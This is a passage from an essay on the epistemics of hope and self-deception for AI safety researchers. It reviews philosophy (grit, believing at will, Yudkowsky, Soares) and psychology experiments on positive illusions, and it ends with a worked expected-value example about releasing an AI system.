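Marušić's view also has a limit that matters for AI safety. Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, compares a graduate student who keeps submitting a paper to a prominent journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine. Even if their odds are similar, the student's persistence seems rational and the gambler's doesn't, because the student's efforts make a decisive difference to whether the journal accepts the paper, while the gambler has no influence once the coin is in the slot. The student can also respond creatively to a rejection, whereas Marušić notes that there is no such thing as creative luck. He concludes that the more an outcome is up to a person, the more room she has to stay confident after setbacks.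 She still considers the evidence, but treats it as information about how difficult the task is.

By this test, the researcher's experiment is like the student's paper. For any one person, humanity's survival is more like the slot machine, though good work may shift the odds slightly. So even a philosopher who lets people believe against the evidence gives a researcher very little license to treat her resolve to help as a reason to believe that humanity will survive.

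Morton and Paul doubt that people usually know whether a difficult goal is up to them. A student who starts a PhD with a strong record and full funding still can't tell whether continued effort will be enough, and her early setbacks are evidence about whether it will. They accept that she should revise her expectations in light of new evidence. But on their account, once she commits herself, that evidence has to be more compelling before she concludes that she won't succeed. A student who is still choosing between subjects may drop English after one disastrous grade, but once she has settled on physics, a single bad exam shouldn't be enough to make her quit.

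They think grit consists partly of this higher threshold. They defend it by arguing that the same evidence often permits more than one rational response. Some people need more evidence than others to change their minds, and within limits neither group is making a mistake. A person with a hard goal has reason to use a permissible threshold that protects her from premature despair. The benefits of persevering influence which threshold she uses, but she never treats them as evidence that she will succeed.

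The account has several safeguards against delusion. The higher threshold applies only to new evidence, so committing to a goal can't improve the odds a person has already worked out. An adult who has repeatedly failed to run a mile in under ten minutes can't make a career as a world-class runner plausible by committing to it. A gritty person also has to keep track of her setbacks and adjust her plans to them. If enough bad news builds up, she should lower her expectations sharply.

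Marušić points out that the first safeguard has an awkward consequence. If only new evidence gets the gentler treatment, a person who investigated less before committing herself has more room to be gritty afterwards. He also asks what she could say to a bookie who has seen the same evidence and offers worse odds. Her real answer is that she needs protection from despair and he doesn't, but that gives him no reason to change his odds.

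While a researcher is developing a safety technique, one failed test needn't change her view that it will work in the end. But when a company asks her whether the technique is reliable enough to depend on, she is in the bookie's position, and the need to keep her spirits up no longer gives her a reason to discount the failure. Grit also suits some circumstances better than others. Morton and Paul argue that people in severe poverty may do better to stay sensitive to signs of failure, since a setback that others could absorb may ruin them. Similarly, a researcher who thinks there are only a few years left to solve alignment has little time to recover from a setback, and may have to abandon a failing approach sooner than an ordinary scientist would.

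### A plan that feels like a prediction

In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky proposed a way to get some of the benefits of confidence without changing any credence. To get out of bed, for example, he looks inward at the place where his mind holds its next movements, puts in an image of himself getting up, and lets it turn into action a few seconds later. The image feels like an expectation that he is about to get up, but he regards it as a plan because it serves to control his body.

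He distinguishes this from trying to believe he is more likely to get up than his past mornings suggest. That would breach the epistemic-instrumental firewall, which he describes as "factual questions absolutely separated from the consequences of believing things." On his account, plans and predictions can feel alike because the human brain happens to reuse some of its predictive machinery for control, but he doesn't think this reveals any deep connection between them. The chess computer Deep Blue kept prediction and planning entirely separate and played well.

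Yudkowsky applies the same method to the end of the world. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that it would be natural to go mad as catastrophe approaches may be writing a script they will later follow, and he declines to write one. He is careful not to describe this as deciding to expect that he will stay sane, because choosing an expectation for its effects would also breach the firewall.

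If a plan and a prediction feel the same, a person could easily inflate a forecast while thinking they were only changing a plan. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) offers a better test than the feeling, which is to look at the person's reasons. Someone who predicts that she will lose a game relies on evidence, such as her opponent's skill, while someone who decides to lose relies on what would be good about losing, such as pleasing a child. Both conclude that they will lose. By this test, Yudkowsky's image of getting up is a plan, because he forms it for the sake of being up. To bet on whether he will get up, he should consider his record of past mornings and the fact that he has just made the plan.

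Yudkowsky contrasts his method with "hyperstition," the deliberate use of beliefs that make themselves true. The word comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group at the University of Warwick in the 1990s that included the philosopher Nick Land. The group distinguished hyperstitions from superstitions, which are merely false, because a hyperstition helps bring about what it describes. The idea has some merit, since a start-up whose founders talk as if it can't fail may attract the staff and money that keep it from failing. In that case, many people's confidence together changes the odds, much as the climber's does.

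Yudkowsky thinks the practice is lying to oneself under a new name. He concedes that it can work, because people who expect it to succeed may overwrite the same internal script that he edits directly. But he objects that they didn't need the false belief to do this. They also keep that belief afterwards and will use it in decisions where it helps nobody.

He expects almost nobody to be able to copy his alternative, and says he himself rarely uses the trick for getting out of bed. The method also applies only to a person's own actions. A researcher can call up the image of sitting down to work at nine o'clock, but no movement she could make would amount to solving alignment.

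James's climber is a harder case. If vividly planning the jump is enough to steady his feet, he can plan first, notice that his chance of success has risen to 70%, and raise his credence to match, without letting his motives influence that credence. If only the belief itself will steady him, he has to choose between two credences, each of which would be accurate if he held it. A rule against considering the consequences of believing gives him no way to prefer the one that helps him get across.

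## Can optimism be chosen?

James's climber, like anyone else, may not be able to choose a credence at will. Doxastic voluntarism is the view that people can choose what they believe. Most philosophers now reject its strongest form, which holds that a person can take up a belief as directly as they can picture a pine tree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024). In 1988 the philosopher William Alston asked his readers whether they could start believing, right now, that the United States is still a British colony, for $500 million. He couldn't, and he doubted that anyone could.

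### Williams's argument

In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams tried to show that this is more than a human weakness. People can't blush at will either, but it's easy to imagine a creature that could. Williams thought that no creature could believe at will. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, quotes his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs aim at truth, so to regard something as one's own belief is to take it to be true.
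2. A person who could acquire a belief at will could acquire it whether or not it was true.
3. So she could not, in full awareness, regard something as her belief and also know that she had acquired it at will.
4. If she had the power to believe at will, she would have to know that she had it.
5. But she couldn't know this if, every time she used the power, she had to believe that she hadn't.

Suppose the researcher whose evidence supports 5% wills herself to believe 50% and remembers doing so. When she next considers the 50% figure, she will recognize that she made it up.

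Barbara Winters objected in 1979 that someone might have the power without knowing it. Jonathan Bennett attacked the last step in 1990 by inventing the Credamites, who occasionally decide to believe something because it would be good to believe it. They choose only claims for which they already have some evidence, and they immediately forget having chosen. Every Credamite knows that he sometimes does this, but he never remembers willing any belief he currently holds. If a friend tells him that he willed a particular belief, he either rejects the claim or loses the belief. Bennett still thought Williams's conclusion was right, but he opened his paper by admitting that he had failed to find a better argument for it.

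Winters defended the narrower claim that nobody can believe something while also believing that their belief has no connection with its truth. Even this claim implies that a pessimist who wants to cheer up might somehow acquire an optimistic belief, but can't keep it while seeing clearly how she acquired it.

Some philosophers think we have more freedom to choose what we believe when the evidence is unclear. Blake Roeber imagines someone walking towards a distant road sign. At some point as the sign comes into focus, the evidence supports believing that it reads "Exit 15" exactly as well as it supports suspending judgement, and Roeber thinks the walker can then do either. Evidence about AI is unclear too, but this freedom would only cover neighboring attitudes, so someone torn between 5% and 10% couldn't use it to choose 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that this debate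 is mostly about outright belief, and that few people have studied whether anyone can control a credence.

People outside philosophy are more willing to say that beliefs can be chosen. In a 2018 study by Turri, Rose and Buckwalter, most participants agreed that characters in short stories could choose what to believe. But Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt found in 2023 that participants also call a belief chosen when someone acquired it by plainly indirect means, so such answers don't show that people think beliefs can be formed on the spot. Cusimano and Goodwin found in 2020 that people think others have more power to change their beliefs than they themselves have to change their own. This may be why "choose to be optimistic" sounds more reasonable to the person giving the advice than to the person receiving it.

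### Answering for a belief nobody chose

Hieronymi agrees with Williams's conclusion but argues for it differently. On her account, to believe something is to be answerable to certain questions. For example, anyone who believes the butler did it can be asked why, and must give a reason that bears on whether he did it.

She distinguishes two kinds of control over beliefs. People exercise evaluative control just by working out what is true, as when a traveler who expects a forty-five-minute drive to the airport learns that the trip will be at rush hour and revises the estimate. Managerial control is the kind people have over ordinary objects, such as coffee cups. They can also exercise it over their own minds by doing something to produce a belief. Suppose you can't sleep because you are worried about friends driving home through a storm. You want to believe that they are safe, so you telephone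 them. Your wish to sleep is a good reason to call, but only what you hear on the phone can justify the conclusion that they are safe.

The Credamites, on this view, don't believe at will. They have an unusually quick way of managing themselves, much like swallowing a pill.

A single fact can support a belief and also make it useful, so the two kinds of reason are easy to mix up. Hieronymi gives the example of a student who has an exam on Wednesday and notices that today is Friday. She has plenty of time to study, so she will probably do well. She also has a weekend ahead, which she won't enjoy if she is worrying. Similarly, an AI researcher might say she is optimistic because there are still several years left. That is some evidence that people will solve alignment, but several years is also a long time to work in despair, and she may not know which of these thoughts is making her optimistic.

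On this account, people can be responsible for beliefs they never chose, because a belief is a person's answer to a question and she has to defend it. The philosopher Miriam McCormick, whose book is the topic of Syndicate's *Belief, Control, and Evidence*, adds that people are responsible for maintaining the processes that produce their beliefs. We blame someone who relies on eyesight she knows is bad. So a researcher who reaches 50% by avoiding bad news is responsible for how she reads as well as for the figure.

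### Four indirect routes

Alston accepted that people can influence their beliefs over time but doubted that they could do so reliably. In a few cases, a person can change a belief at once by changing the facts. In Richard Feldman's example, you can come to believe that your office lights are off by turning them off. Nobody can secure humanity's survival with such an immediate act, so anyone who wants to be more optimistic about it needs a slower method.

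The best-known method of choosing a belief comes from Pascal, who advised people convinced by his wager, but unable to believe in God, to attend mass and take holy water. The equivalent for a pessimist about AI might be to pay into a pension and make ten-year plans. Pascal's method works on habits and feelings, takes a lot of time, and may not work. If it does work, it can be hard to undo, as with Kelly's convert, who stopped accepting the wager but went on believing.

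Choosing whom to spend time with and what to read changes the evidence a person sees. A researcher who leaves a pessimistic office for an optimistic one will hear better versions of the hopeful arguments, and some of those arguments may be right. If she had previously heard only one side, her credence may become more accurate. But if she picked ten colleagues because they all put the chance of success at 50%, she learns almost nothing new from their agreement. She has to remember how she chose them, which will weaken the optimism she hoped to gain.

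Selective attention changes what comes to mind without changing the evidence. A climber on a narrow ridge does well to think about the next hold rather than the drop. But if someone asks her to estimate her chances of crossing safely, the things she has been focusing on will come to mind first and seem more important than they are.

Not looking at evidence is different again, because it can't raise a credence by itself. If a test is equally likely to move a researcher from 30% to 50% or to 10%, skipping it leaves her at 30%. This protects whatever optimism she already has but leads to worse decisions. For the expedition leader, attempting the summit at 10% odds had an expected value of 6. If she could read a perfect forecast of the conditions, she would climb only when they were good, and her expected value would be 0.1 × 96 = 9.6. By refusing to read it, she would lose 3.6, more than a third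 of what she could have had.

People may also drift towards a convenient belief without following any method. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this in two experiments with 688 participants, published in 2019 as "Deception and self-deception." Participants did a mentally demanding task. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had done well. Before the meetings, everyone privately estimated their own performance. The people who knew about the money were significantly more overconfident than the rest. The offer came after the task, so it can't have improved their performance, and the estimates were private, so they weren't just bluffing. Someone who spends a week pitching a safety project to funders has a similar incentive, and may sincerely give it better odds by the end.

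### Forgetting the bad news

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modeled self-deception mathematically in "Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation" (2002). A person in their model wants to persevere with a project but expects to be tempted to give up later. Confidence in her ability would keep her going, so she has a motive to forget bad news now. But her later self may know that she tends to forget bad news.

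Suppose a researcher sends her safety method to colleagues, who will write to her only if they find a serious flaw. There is a chance *q* that the news is good and no letter comes. If a letter does come, she forgets it with probability *s*. Months later she can't recall any letter. This could have happened in two ways. Either none came, which has probability *q*, or one came and she forgot it, which has probability (1 − *q*)*s*. Her credence that the news was good should therefore be:

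q / (q + (1 − q)s)

With *q* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.8, this is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.56), or about 0.35. Forgetting has raised her credence by only five percentage points. This gain disappears on average, because 14% of the time she remembers a letter and her credence falls to 0, so her average credence is 0.86 × 0.35, which is 0.3 again.

She has also lost a way to be certain that the news was good. If she were in the habit of remembering letters, not remembering one would have given her that certainty. Now her credence that the news was good can't rise above 0.35, even when her colleagues found nothing wrong.

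To reach a credence of 1, she must believe that she never forgets bad news. If she thinks she forgets a fifth of it but actually forgets four-fifths, her credence ends up at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.14), or about 0.68. So self-deception works only on people who don't fully allow for it, and she can be wrong about her method only if she is already wrong about her memory. The same is true of the Credamites, since one who kept count of how often he willed his beliefs would have to put less trust in every belief he was likely to have willed.

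### Soares's compartments

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, has described knowingly deceiving himself. He recommended several techniques for doing this in *Dark Arts of Rationality* (Soares, 2014). He started from the premise that people have no direct control over their motivation, so they may have to trick themselves into feeling motivated.

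The mildest technique was to start treating a means as an end. An aspiring rock star will probably write better songs if she comes to love music for its own sake. Soares also kept some beliefs in what he called compartments. Outside the compartment, he thought it moderately probable that he could understand any idea a human had ever had. Inside it, he was certain, and this helped him when a technical subject seemed far beyond him. In another compartment, he believed his willpower never ran out. When readers asked how to build a compartment, he told them to collect evidence for the belief, ignore evidence against it, count every success and not let any failure change it. This is roughly the selective memory that Bénabou and Tirole describe, but done deliberately.

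Soares said he never fully believed these things. He acted as if he did, which is closer to acceptance than to belief, and he reported that this was enough to make him more productive. Their formula implies that this shouldn't have worked, since he knew exactly what he was leaving out, but the formula is about what a person should believe on reflection.

His most extreme technique was to make himself feel that something he consciously rejected was true. He thought that dangerous AI was one possibility among several and probably decades away. But he worked much harder when he felt in his gut that only 15 years were left, so he cultivated that feeling and maintained it constantly. The belief he found most motivating was thus more alarming than his considered view. A 15-year countdown from 2014 would end in 2029, which seems less far-fetched now than it did then, but evidence wasn't his reason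 for adopting it. He warned that the technique could cause guilt and intense stress, and didn't recommend it to others.

A reader who had done something similar reported burnout and emotional trauma, and found it hard to respond to new evidence while they were completely convinced on an intuitive level. Another commenter objected that saying "it's false, but it's useful" ends curiosity, and that it is better to ask why a false belief should be useful and whether a true one would be more useful.

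The most detailed reply was *A Dialogue on Doublethink* (2014). Its writer had once been chronically late, and had learned to look at a deadline, move it earlier in their mind and hide the memory of the real one. This worked so well that they took about three months to notice what they were doing. They gave it up because of its side effects, and are now sometimes late again. Their boyfriend had complained for months that they seemed to resent his requests, and they had sincerely denied it. Soon after renouncing self-deception, they noticed a small stab of discomfort at one of his requests and realized he had been right. They began to catch such moments several times a day, up from a couple of times a week. They argue that a person can push an awkward thought aside in a fraction of a second, too quickly to decide whether to allow self-deception in that case, so anyone who allows a few exceptions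 ends up with many they never approved.

Soares replied that many people he knew, including some who reasoned better than he did, were held back by a lack of motivation rather than by inaccurate beliefs. He admitted that he couldn't tell whether his techniques had caused his success, which might have come from luck or genes. Each side relied mainly on one person's observations of their own mind, which are weak evidence, particularly about self-deception. The *Dialogue* does have the advantage of drawing on its writer's experience of both ways of living.

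Soares has since changed his mind. In a note at the top of *Dark Arts of Rationality*, apparently added in the spring of 2023, he disclaims the post and promises readers all the same benefits "without once compromising your epistemics," but he doesn't explain how. One of the original commenters had already suggested a way, based on their experience as a wrestler. Their coach used to say that anyone who can't believe they'll win will lose. The wrestler thought such a belief would collapse at the first setback, so before each match they accepted that they might well lose, then gave their whole attention to winning. They won a few matches that nobody had expected them to win.

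## Do optimistic illusions improve persistence and performance?

Psychologists can go beyond single cases such as Soares's and the wrestler's by raising the confidence of randomly chosen people and leaving others doubtful. In these experiments, optimism made people somewhat more persistent but improved their performance much less.

### Taylor and Brown's claim

A *positive illusion* is a belief about oneself or one's prospects that is rosier than the evidence warrants. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued that most people overrate their own qualities, overestimate how much control they have, and expect their future to be better than other people's. Taylor and Brown thought that these illusions help people to be happy, care for others and work productively, whereas psychologists had long regarded contact with reality as a mark of mental health.

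Taylor and Brown argued that people who expect to succeed try harder and for longer, which makes them more successful. Some of this effort goes into hopeless tasks, but they expected persistence to help more often than giving up. In one set of studies they cited, children who felt in control of a task responded to failure by looking for ways to overcome it, while "helpless" children who had performed just as well were more easily discouraged. In a footnote, they conceded that people can persist endlessly at an impossible task, and that studies had found conflicting evidence on whether confident people are more prone to this.

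Most of this evidence was correlational, and people who do well have good reason to think highly of themselves. Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, reviewed the logic and the studies and concluded that the benefit to mental health was unproven. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited*, replied that the critics had focused on three pages that only document how common illusions are, and that the case for their benefits came in the next section.

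One piece of evidence for the theory has since weakened. Taylor and Brown reported that mildly depressed people judge their own control more accurately than others do, an idea known as depressive realism. It comes from a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, in which students pressed a button and judged how much they controlled a light. Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with 246 people online and 134 students, and didn't find that depressed participants were more accurate. In the online group, more depressed people overestimated their control more. So a researcher's gloom isn't good evidence that she sees the odds clearly.

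The link between illusions and happiness has held up better. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined 299 samples totaling almost 127,000 people to study self-enhancement, the tendency to have an unrealistically positive view of oneself. Self-enhancement correlated at 0.18 with self-reported well-being and at 0.12 with well-being as reported by others. In ten studies that followed people over time, it also predicted later well-being (coefficient 0.14). These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in well-being. Strangers rated self-enhancers slightly more favorably than they rated others (0.11), but people who had already met them did not (−0.04).

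It isn't clear that the illusion itself helps. Suppose two students both think their reasoning is excellent, but only one is right. The mistaken student should be better off if illusions help, but the two should do equally well if all that matters is thinking well of oneself. In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) tested these and other hypotheses against each other in five studies with 2,823 people. A positive self-view best predicted most measures of adjustment, whether or not ability justified it. They found little support for the popular idea that a slight illusion is ideal, or for the idea that accuracy is.

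All these results concern happiness and reputation. They give a researcher some reason to expect that she would feel better if she overrated herself a little, but they don't show whether her research would improve.

### Telling people they will do well

Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested performance directly, but first they asked what people think of optimism. In one story, participants read that a woman called Jane had just invested in a business with a 65% chance of success, and said what she should believe her chance was. When Jane needed motivation to work hard, they recommended a figure above the true one, by about 8 percentage points on average across several such stories. When she had to make important decisions based on her chances, they recommended a figure close to the truth.

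In a further experiment, participants estimated how much a person's outlook changes the result. They thought that someone who overestimated a 70% chance by 15 points would raise that chance by about 3.4 points if the outcome depended on their own actions, and by only 0.5 if it didn't. So these participants expected optimism to work mainly through what people do. Even by their estimates, the gain would be less than a quarter of the overestimate, far too little to make the belief accurate.

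Tenney and her colleagues then measured the real effect. They gave volunteers a practice test, then told them at random that they would probably do well or badly on the main test. In the age-guessing experiment, people told they would get 70% right expected to get 66%, and those told 30% expected 44%. Other participants, who knew how the experiment worked, predicted the scores and in most cases could win a prize for accuracy.

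| Task | Score of those told they'd do well | Score of those told they'd do badly | Predicted score, told well | Predicted score, told badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% | 46.5% |
| Math test, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% | 54.9% |
| Math test, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% | 46.7% |
| Math test, second online version | 38.4% | 45.0% | 64.7% | 50.1% |
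| *Where's Waldo?* puzzles solved, out of 12 | 5.57 | 5.29 | 8.14 | 6.08 |

The predictors expected a large benefit every time, but it never appeared. The doubtful group even did better on the second online math test, probably because it happened to include slightly better mathematicians.

The *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which people look for a small figure in a crowded picture, are the most informative because participants could give up whenever they liked. The optimists searched for 15.0 minutes on average and the doubtful group for 12.4, so optimism made people persist. But the optimists solved only 0.28 more puzzles for their extra 2.6 minutes, or one for every nine extra minutes, whereas the doubtful group solved about one every two minutes. The optimists seem to have spent the extra time on pictures they were already stuck on.

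The difference of 0.28 wasn't statistically significant. Given the spread of the scores, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight loss to a modest gain of about 0.85 of a puzzle. The experiment rules out the gain of two puzzles that the predictors expected.

A better-known experiment had suggested that confidence could have a much larger effect. In 2010, Damisch, Stoberock and Mussweiler gave 28 students a golf ball and told some of them that it was lucky. Those students holed about 6.4 putts out of 10, compared with 4.8 for the rest, and further experiments with lucky charms suggested that such gains came from higher confidence. Calin-Jageman and Caldwell repeated the golf experiment twice in 2014, with over 100 people each time, and the lucky ball made no difference.

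### Confidence as a result of success

Confident people tend to perform well outside the laboratory. Psychologists call a person's belief in their ability to do a task *self-efficacy*, and for decades many of them advised managers to raise it in their employees. But confident workers may also differ from doubtful ones in talent and experience. Following one person through many attempts is more informative, because it shows whether they do better after feeling more confident.

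Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*, combined studies of this kind. A person's self-efficacy correlated at 0.23 with their next performance. But people usually get better and feel more confident with practice, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. When Sitzmann and Yeo controlled for this steady trend, the correlation fell to 0.06, which wasn't significant. Past performance correlated at about 0.4 with later self-efficacy. Richard, Diefendorff and Martin's *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (2006) found a similar pattern among students taking a series of exams and learners doing a computer task. Doing well made people more confident afterwards, but the researchers found no evidence that confidence improved later results.

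Confidence can even harm performance. In 2002 Jeffrey Vancouver and his colleagues published *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, based on Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden pattern from feedback on their guesses. *Overconfidence in Self-Efficacy* explains that the experimenters made some players overconfident by rigging the first few puzzles so that their guesses were right. In the first study, with 87 students, players whose confidence had risen in this way did worse on the next game. In the second, with 104 students, players with more self-efficacy were more likely to be overconfident about how well they had used the feedback, and so made more logical errors.

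Vancouver's explanation comes from control theory, which treats a person as working, like a thermostat, to close the gap between the current state and a goal. Someone who feels confident sees a smaller gap and so puts in less effort. In Mastermind, this means guessing without checking that the guess fits all the earlier clues. Similarly, a researcher who is sure that her safety technique works may test it less.

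Confidence may still sometimes help. Someone who thinks a task is hopeless may never start it, and the Mastermind players had no choice about starting. Among workers with similar intelligence, personality and experience, self-efficacy predicts performance on simple tasks but not on moderately or highly complex ones, and alignment research is surely complex.

Researchers can easily mistake a statistical artifact for a benefit of optimism. A 2007 study reported that very overconfident children kept up their performance on a memory task better than other children. In *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* (2026), Hu, Zhao and colleagues replicated the pattern with 30 children aged six to eight but attributed it to such an artifact. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After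 All*, the highly overconfident group had started with lower scores, and the two groups ended up level.

For example, suppose two children can each usually remember six items out of ten, and both predict eight. One has a bad first round and scores four, so she looks very overconfident. The other has a good round and scores seven, so he looks nearly accurate. If both return to six in the next round, she gains two and he loses one. Overconfidence then seems to have helped, although the children are equally able and made the same prediction. People may be making the same mistake when they credit a founder's recovery from a terrible first year to self-belief.

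### Pleasant daydreams

Imagining success is different from expecting it, and seems to have a worse effect on effort. In four experiments on positive fantasies, reported in 2011, Kappes and Oettingen asked some people to daydream about a future in which everything went well, and compared them with people who imagined it going badly, questioned it or thought about something neutral. The positive daydreamers had less energy afterwards, by measures that included blood pressure. Those who daydreamed about a good week ahead also got less done that week. Kappes and Oettingen suggest that people who enjoy imagining a success relax as if they had already achieved it.

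Gabriele Oettingen's alternative is *mental contrasting*, in which a person imagines getting what she wants and then imagines the main obstacle in her way. In Oettingen's experiments, this made people try harder when they had good reason to expect success and let go of the goal when they didn't. In 2021, Wang, Wang and Gai reviewed studies that combined the technique with specific plans for dealing with the obstacle. They estimated that the combination improved progress towards goals by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a modest effect but larger than any Tenney's team found from optimism.

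The technique depends on the forecast being reasonable and doesn't require anyone to inflate it. So the researcher who gives alignment a 5% chance may well lose heart if she contrasts the survival of humanity with the obstacles to it. But applying the technique to an experiment that she has an 80% chance of finishing by June should help her finish.

### Deciding and doing

Tenney's participants wanted Jane to be accurate when she made decisions and optimistic when she carried them out. There is some evidence that people already think a little like this. Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a *deliberative* mindset, in which a person is still weighing whether to do something, from an *implemental* one, in which she has decided and is planning how to do it. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, used this distinction to answer the objection to Taylor's earlier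 work that people who explain away bad news should make terrible decisions. Perhaps people avoid this by being fairly realistic when they choose a goal and more optimistic once they pursue it.

To test this, they asked some students to name an unresolved personal problem, such as whether to go to graduate school. These students listed the likely consequences of making a change and of leaving things alone, and gave each one a probability. Other students took a project they had already decided on and wrote down five steps towards it, including when, where and how they would take each one. A control group did neither exercise. Everyone then rated how likely they and the average student were to suffer various misfortunes. A score of zero means a person feels no safer than average, and higher scores mean they feel safer.

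In their second study, students who had been deliberating scored 3.4 and the planners scored 8.3 for misfortunes that people think they can control, such as divorce or a drinking problem. For misfortunes that seem harder to control, such as diabetes, the scores were 2.4 and 5.0. The planners also rated their own talents more highly and were in a much better mood.

Illusions were therefore weaker during deliberation, but they didn't go away. Deliberating students still thought they were safer and more talented than their peers, and they were about as optimistic about risk as the control group, who scored 3.1 for the controllable misfortunes. This suggests that planning inflates people's sense of safety, rather than that deliberating corrects it. In these studies, Taylor and Gollwitzer didn't check whether the planners' optimism helped them complete their projects, and the results from Tenney's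 team are a reason to doubt that it helped much.

Someone choosing a research strategy should compare the candidates, including leaving the field, and write down her probabilities before she decides. If she has already started to plan one approach in detail, she is in a poor state to judge whether it is the best one. Once she has chosen, she can focus on the next steps. She should not keep reopening the choice, since deliberation put the students in a distinctly worse mood.

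But a researcher has to keep deciding after she starts work, because every disappointing result raises the question of whether to carry on. By then she is deep in her plans, and she will be most inclined to dismiss the risks she believes are under her control, such as an error in her own code or a flaw in how she tests a model. She can compare her present confidence with her probabilities from the earlier decision. If her confidence has risen from 20% to 50% without any encouraging results, the planning may have caused the increase.

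### Founders and inventors

In *Overconfidence*, Collins cites a study of American manufacturing in which more than 60% of new entrants had left the market within five years, and almost 80% within ten. These exit rates don't prove that the founders were too optimistic, because a small chance of a fortune can be worth taking, as the expedition leader's 10% chance of reaching the summit was.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo looked for overconfidence more directly in a 1999 experiment in which people decided whether to enter a market with room for only a few winners. A random draw ranked the entrants in some rounds, and a test of skill or knowledge ranked them in others. More people entered when skill mattered, so entrants earned less. They apparently considered their own ability but forgot that their competitors had also chosen to take part.

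The clearest evidence on persistence comes from inventors who had received accurate assessments of their inventions. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes Thomas Åstebro's research on a Canadian program that assessed inventions for a small fee. The program gave its lowest grade to 411 projects. Only five reached the market, and none succeeded. Yet 47% of the inventors who were told their projects were hopeless carried on, and on average they doubled their losses before giving up. Optimism may well have kept them going, but they would have done better to stop.

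Confidence can help founders in a way it doesn't help puzzle solvers, because founders have to win over other people. Like Schwardmann and van der Weele, Soldà (2020) found that people grow overconfident when they expect to persuade others. Participants also looked for information in ways likely to bring flattering feedback, and their extra confidence made them more persuasive. This could be an advantage for a founder who needs investors, but it hurts the investors if they fund the most confident person instead of the one with the best product.

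### When a small bias is cheap

The evidence so far suggests that optimism makes people happier and more persistent without improving their results much. Some economists think a little of it is worthwhile anyway. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people enjoy looking forward to good things. An optimist enjoys this more but makes worse decisions, because she acts on mistaken beliefs. Brunnermeier and Parker ask which beliefs would maximize a person's lifetime well-being, counting both effects.

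A simple example gives the main idea. Suppose a researcher has to decide what fraction of her year, *x*, to spend on a project whose chance of success is *p*. Let the value of her choice be

100 × (px − x²/2)

where the second term is the cost of neglecting her other work, which rises faster the more time she takes from it. The best choice is to set *x* equal to *p*. She doesn't know *p*, so she sets *x* equal to her credence, *c*, and a little algebra shows that this loses her

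50 × (c − p)²

compared with the best choice. If *p* is 0.4, the best she can do is 8. With a credence of 0.5 she loses only 0.5. With 0.6 she loses 2, and with 0.8 she loses all 8. Each time she doubles the error, she quadruples the loss.

At first, the pleasure of looking forward grows much faster than the loss in results. She believes the project is worth 50c², so she looks forward to 8 at an accurate 0.4 and 12.5 at 0.5. She gains 4.5 in anticipation and loses 0.5 in results. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order, meaning that the loss is negligible by comparison when the bias is small enough. This is because her results are best when her belief is accurate, and they change little near that maximum.

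Brunnermeier and Parker's argument is about happiness. They assume that optimism makes results worse, and claim only that a small amount of it does little damage. The same reasoning would apply if optimism increased motivation. A slight bias might help someone who puts off important work to get started, while doing little harm to her other decisions.

It also isn't advice that anyone could follow, because in the model the mind sets the bias unconsciously and people don't know they have it. A researcher who read the paper and decided to add ten points to her forecast would face Williams's problem, because she would know where the ten points came from. Brunnermeier and Parker also rule out anything like Soares's compartments. They assume that a person can't enjoy believing she will be rich tomorrow while saving as if she won't be.

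If people's biases were close to the best ones for their happiness, mild optimists should be happier than realists. David de Meza and Chris Dawson compared the two in 2021, using a survey that had followed about 1,600 people in Britain for 18 years. Each year people said how they expected their finances to change, and a year later they reported what had happened. Well-being was highest among people whose expectations were about right, lower among optimists, and lowest among pessimists. This suggests that over many years, disappointment and poor decisions can outweigh the pleasure of looking forward. But it doesn't prove that mistaken expectations cause unhappiness, and the comparison covers only optimism about money.

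The argument also fails when the bias is large, because going from 5% to 50% moves the researcher far from the optimum. In the example above, with *p* at 0.05, the best possible value is about 0.13, and a researcher who believed 50% would lose about 10.

The case for a small illusion is also weaker for someone who is already biased, so anyone relying on it has to be sure that she isn't. If the researcher's credence has drifted from 0.4 to 0.6 while pitching her project to funders, raising it by another 0.1 for morale adds 2.5 to her loss, five times as much as the first 0.1 would have added.

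Optimistic bias is more dangerous still in yes-or-no decisions with a terrible downside. Suppose releasing an AI system gains 1 if the system is safe and loses 99 if it isn't. A release then makes sense only if the chance that the system is safe is above 99%. If the real chance is 98%, the expected value of a release is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1. A bias of just over one percentage point is enough to make the company release the system, with an expected loss as large as the gain from a safe release. The researcher could spend slightly too long on her project, but the company must either release the system or not, so a tiny error in belief can reverse its decision.

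### Slow feedback and expensive mistakes

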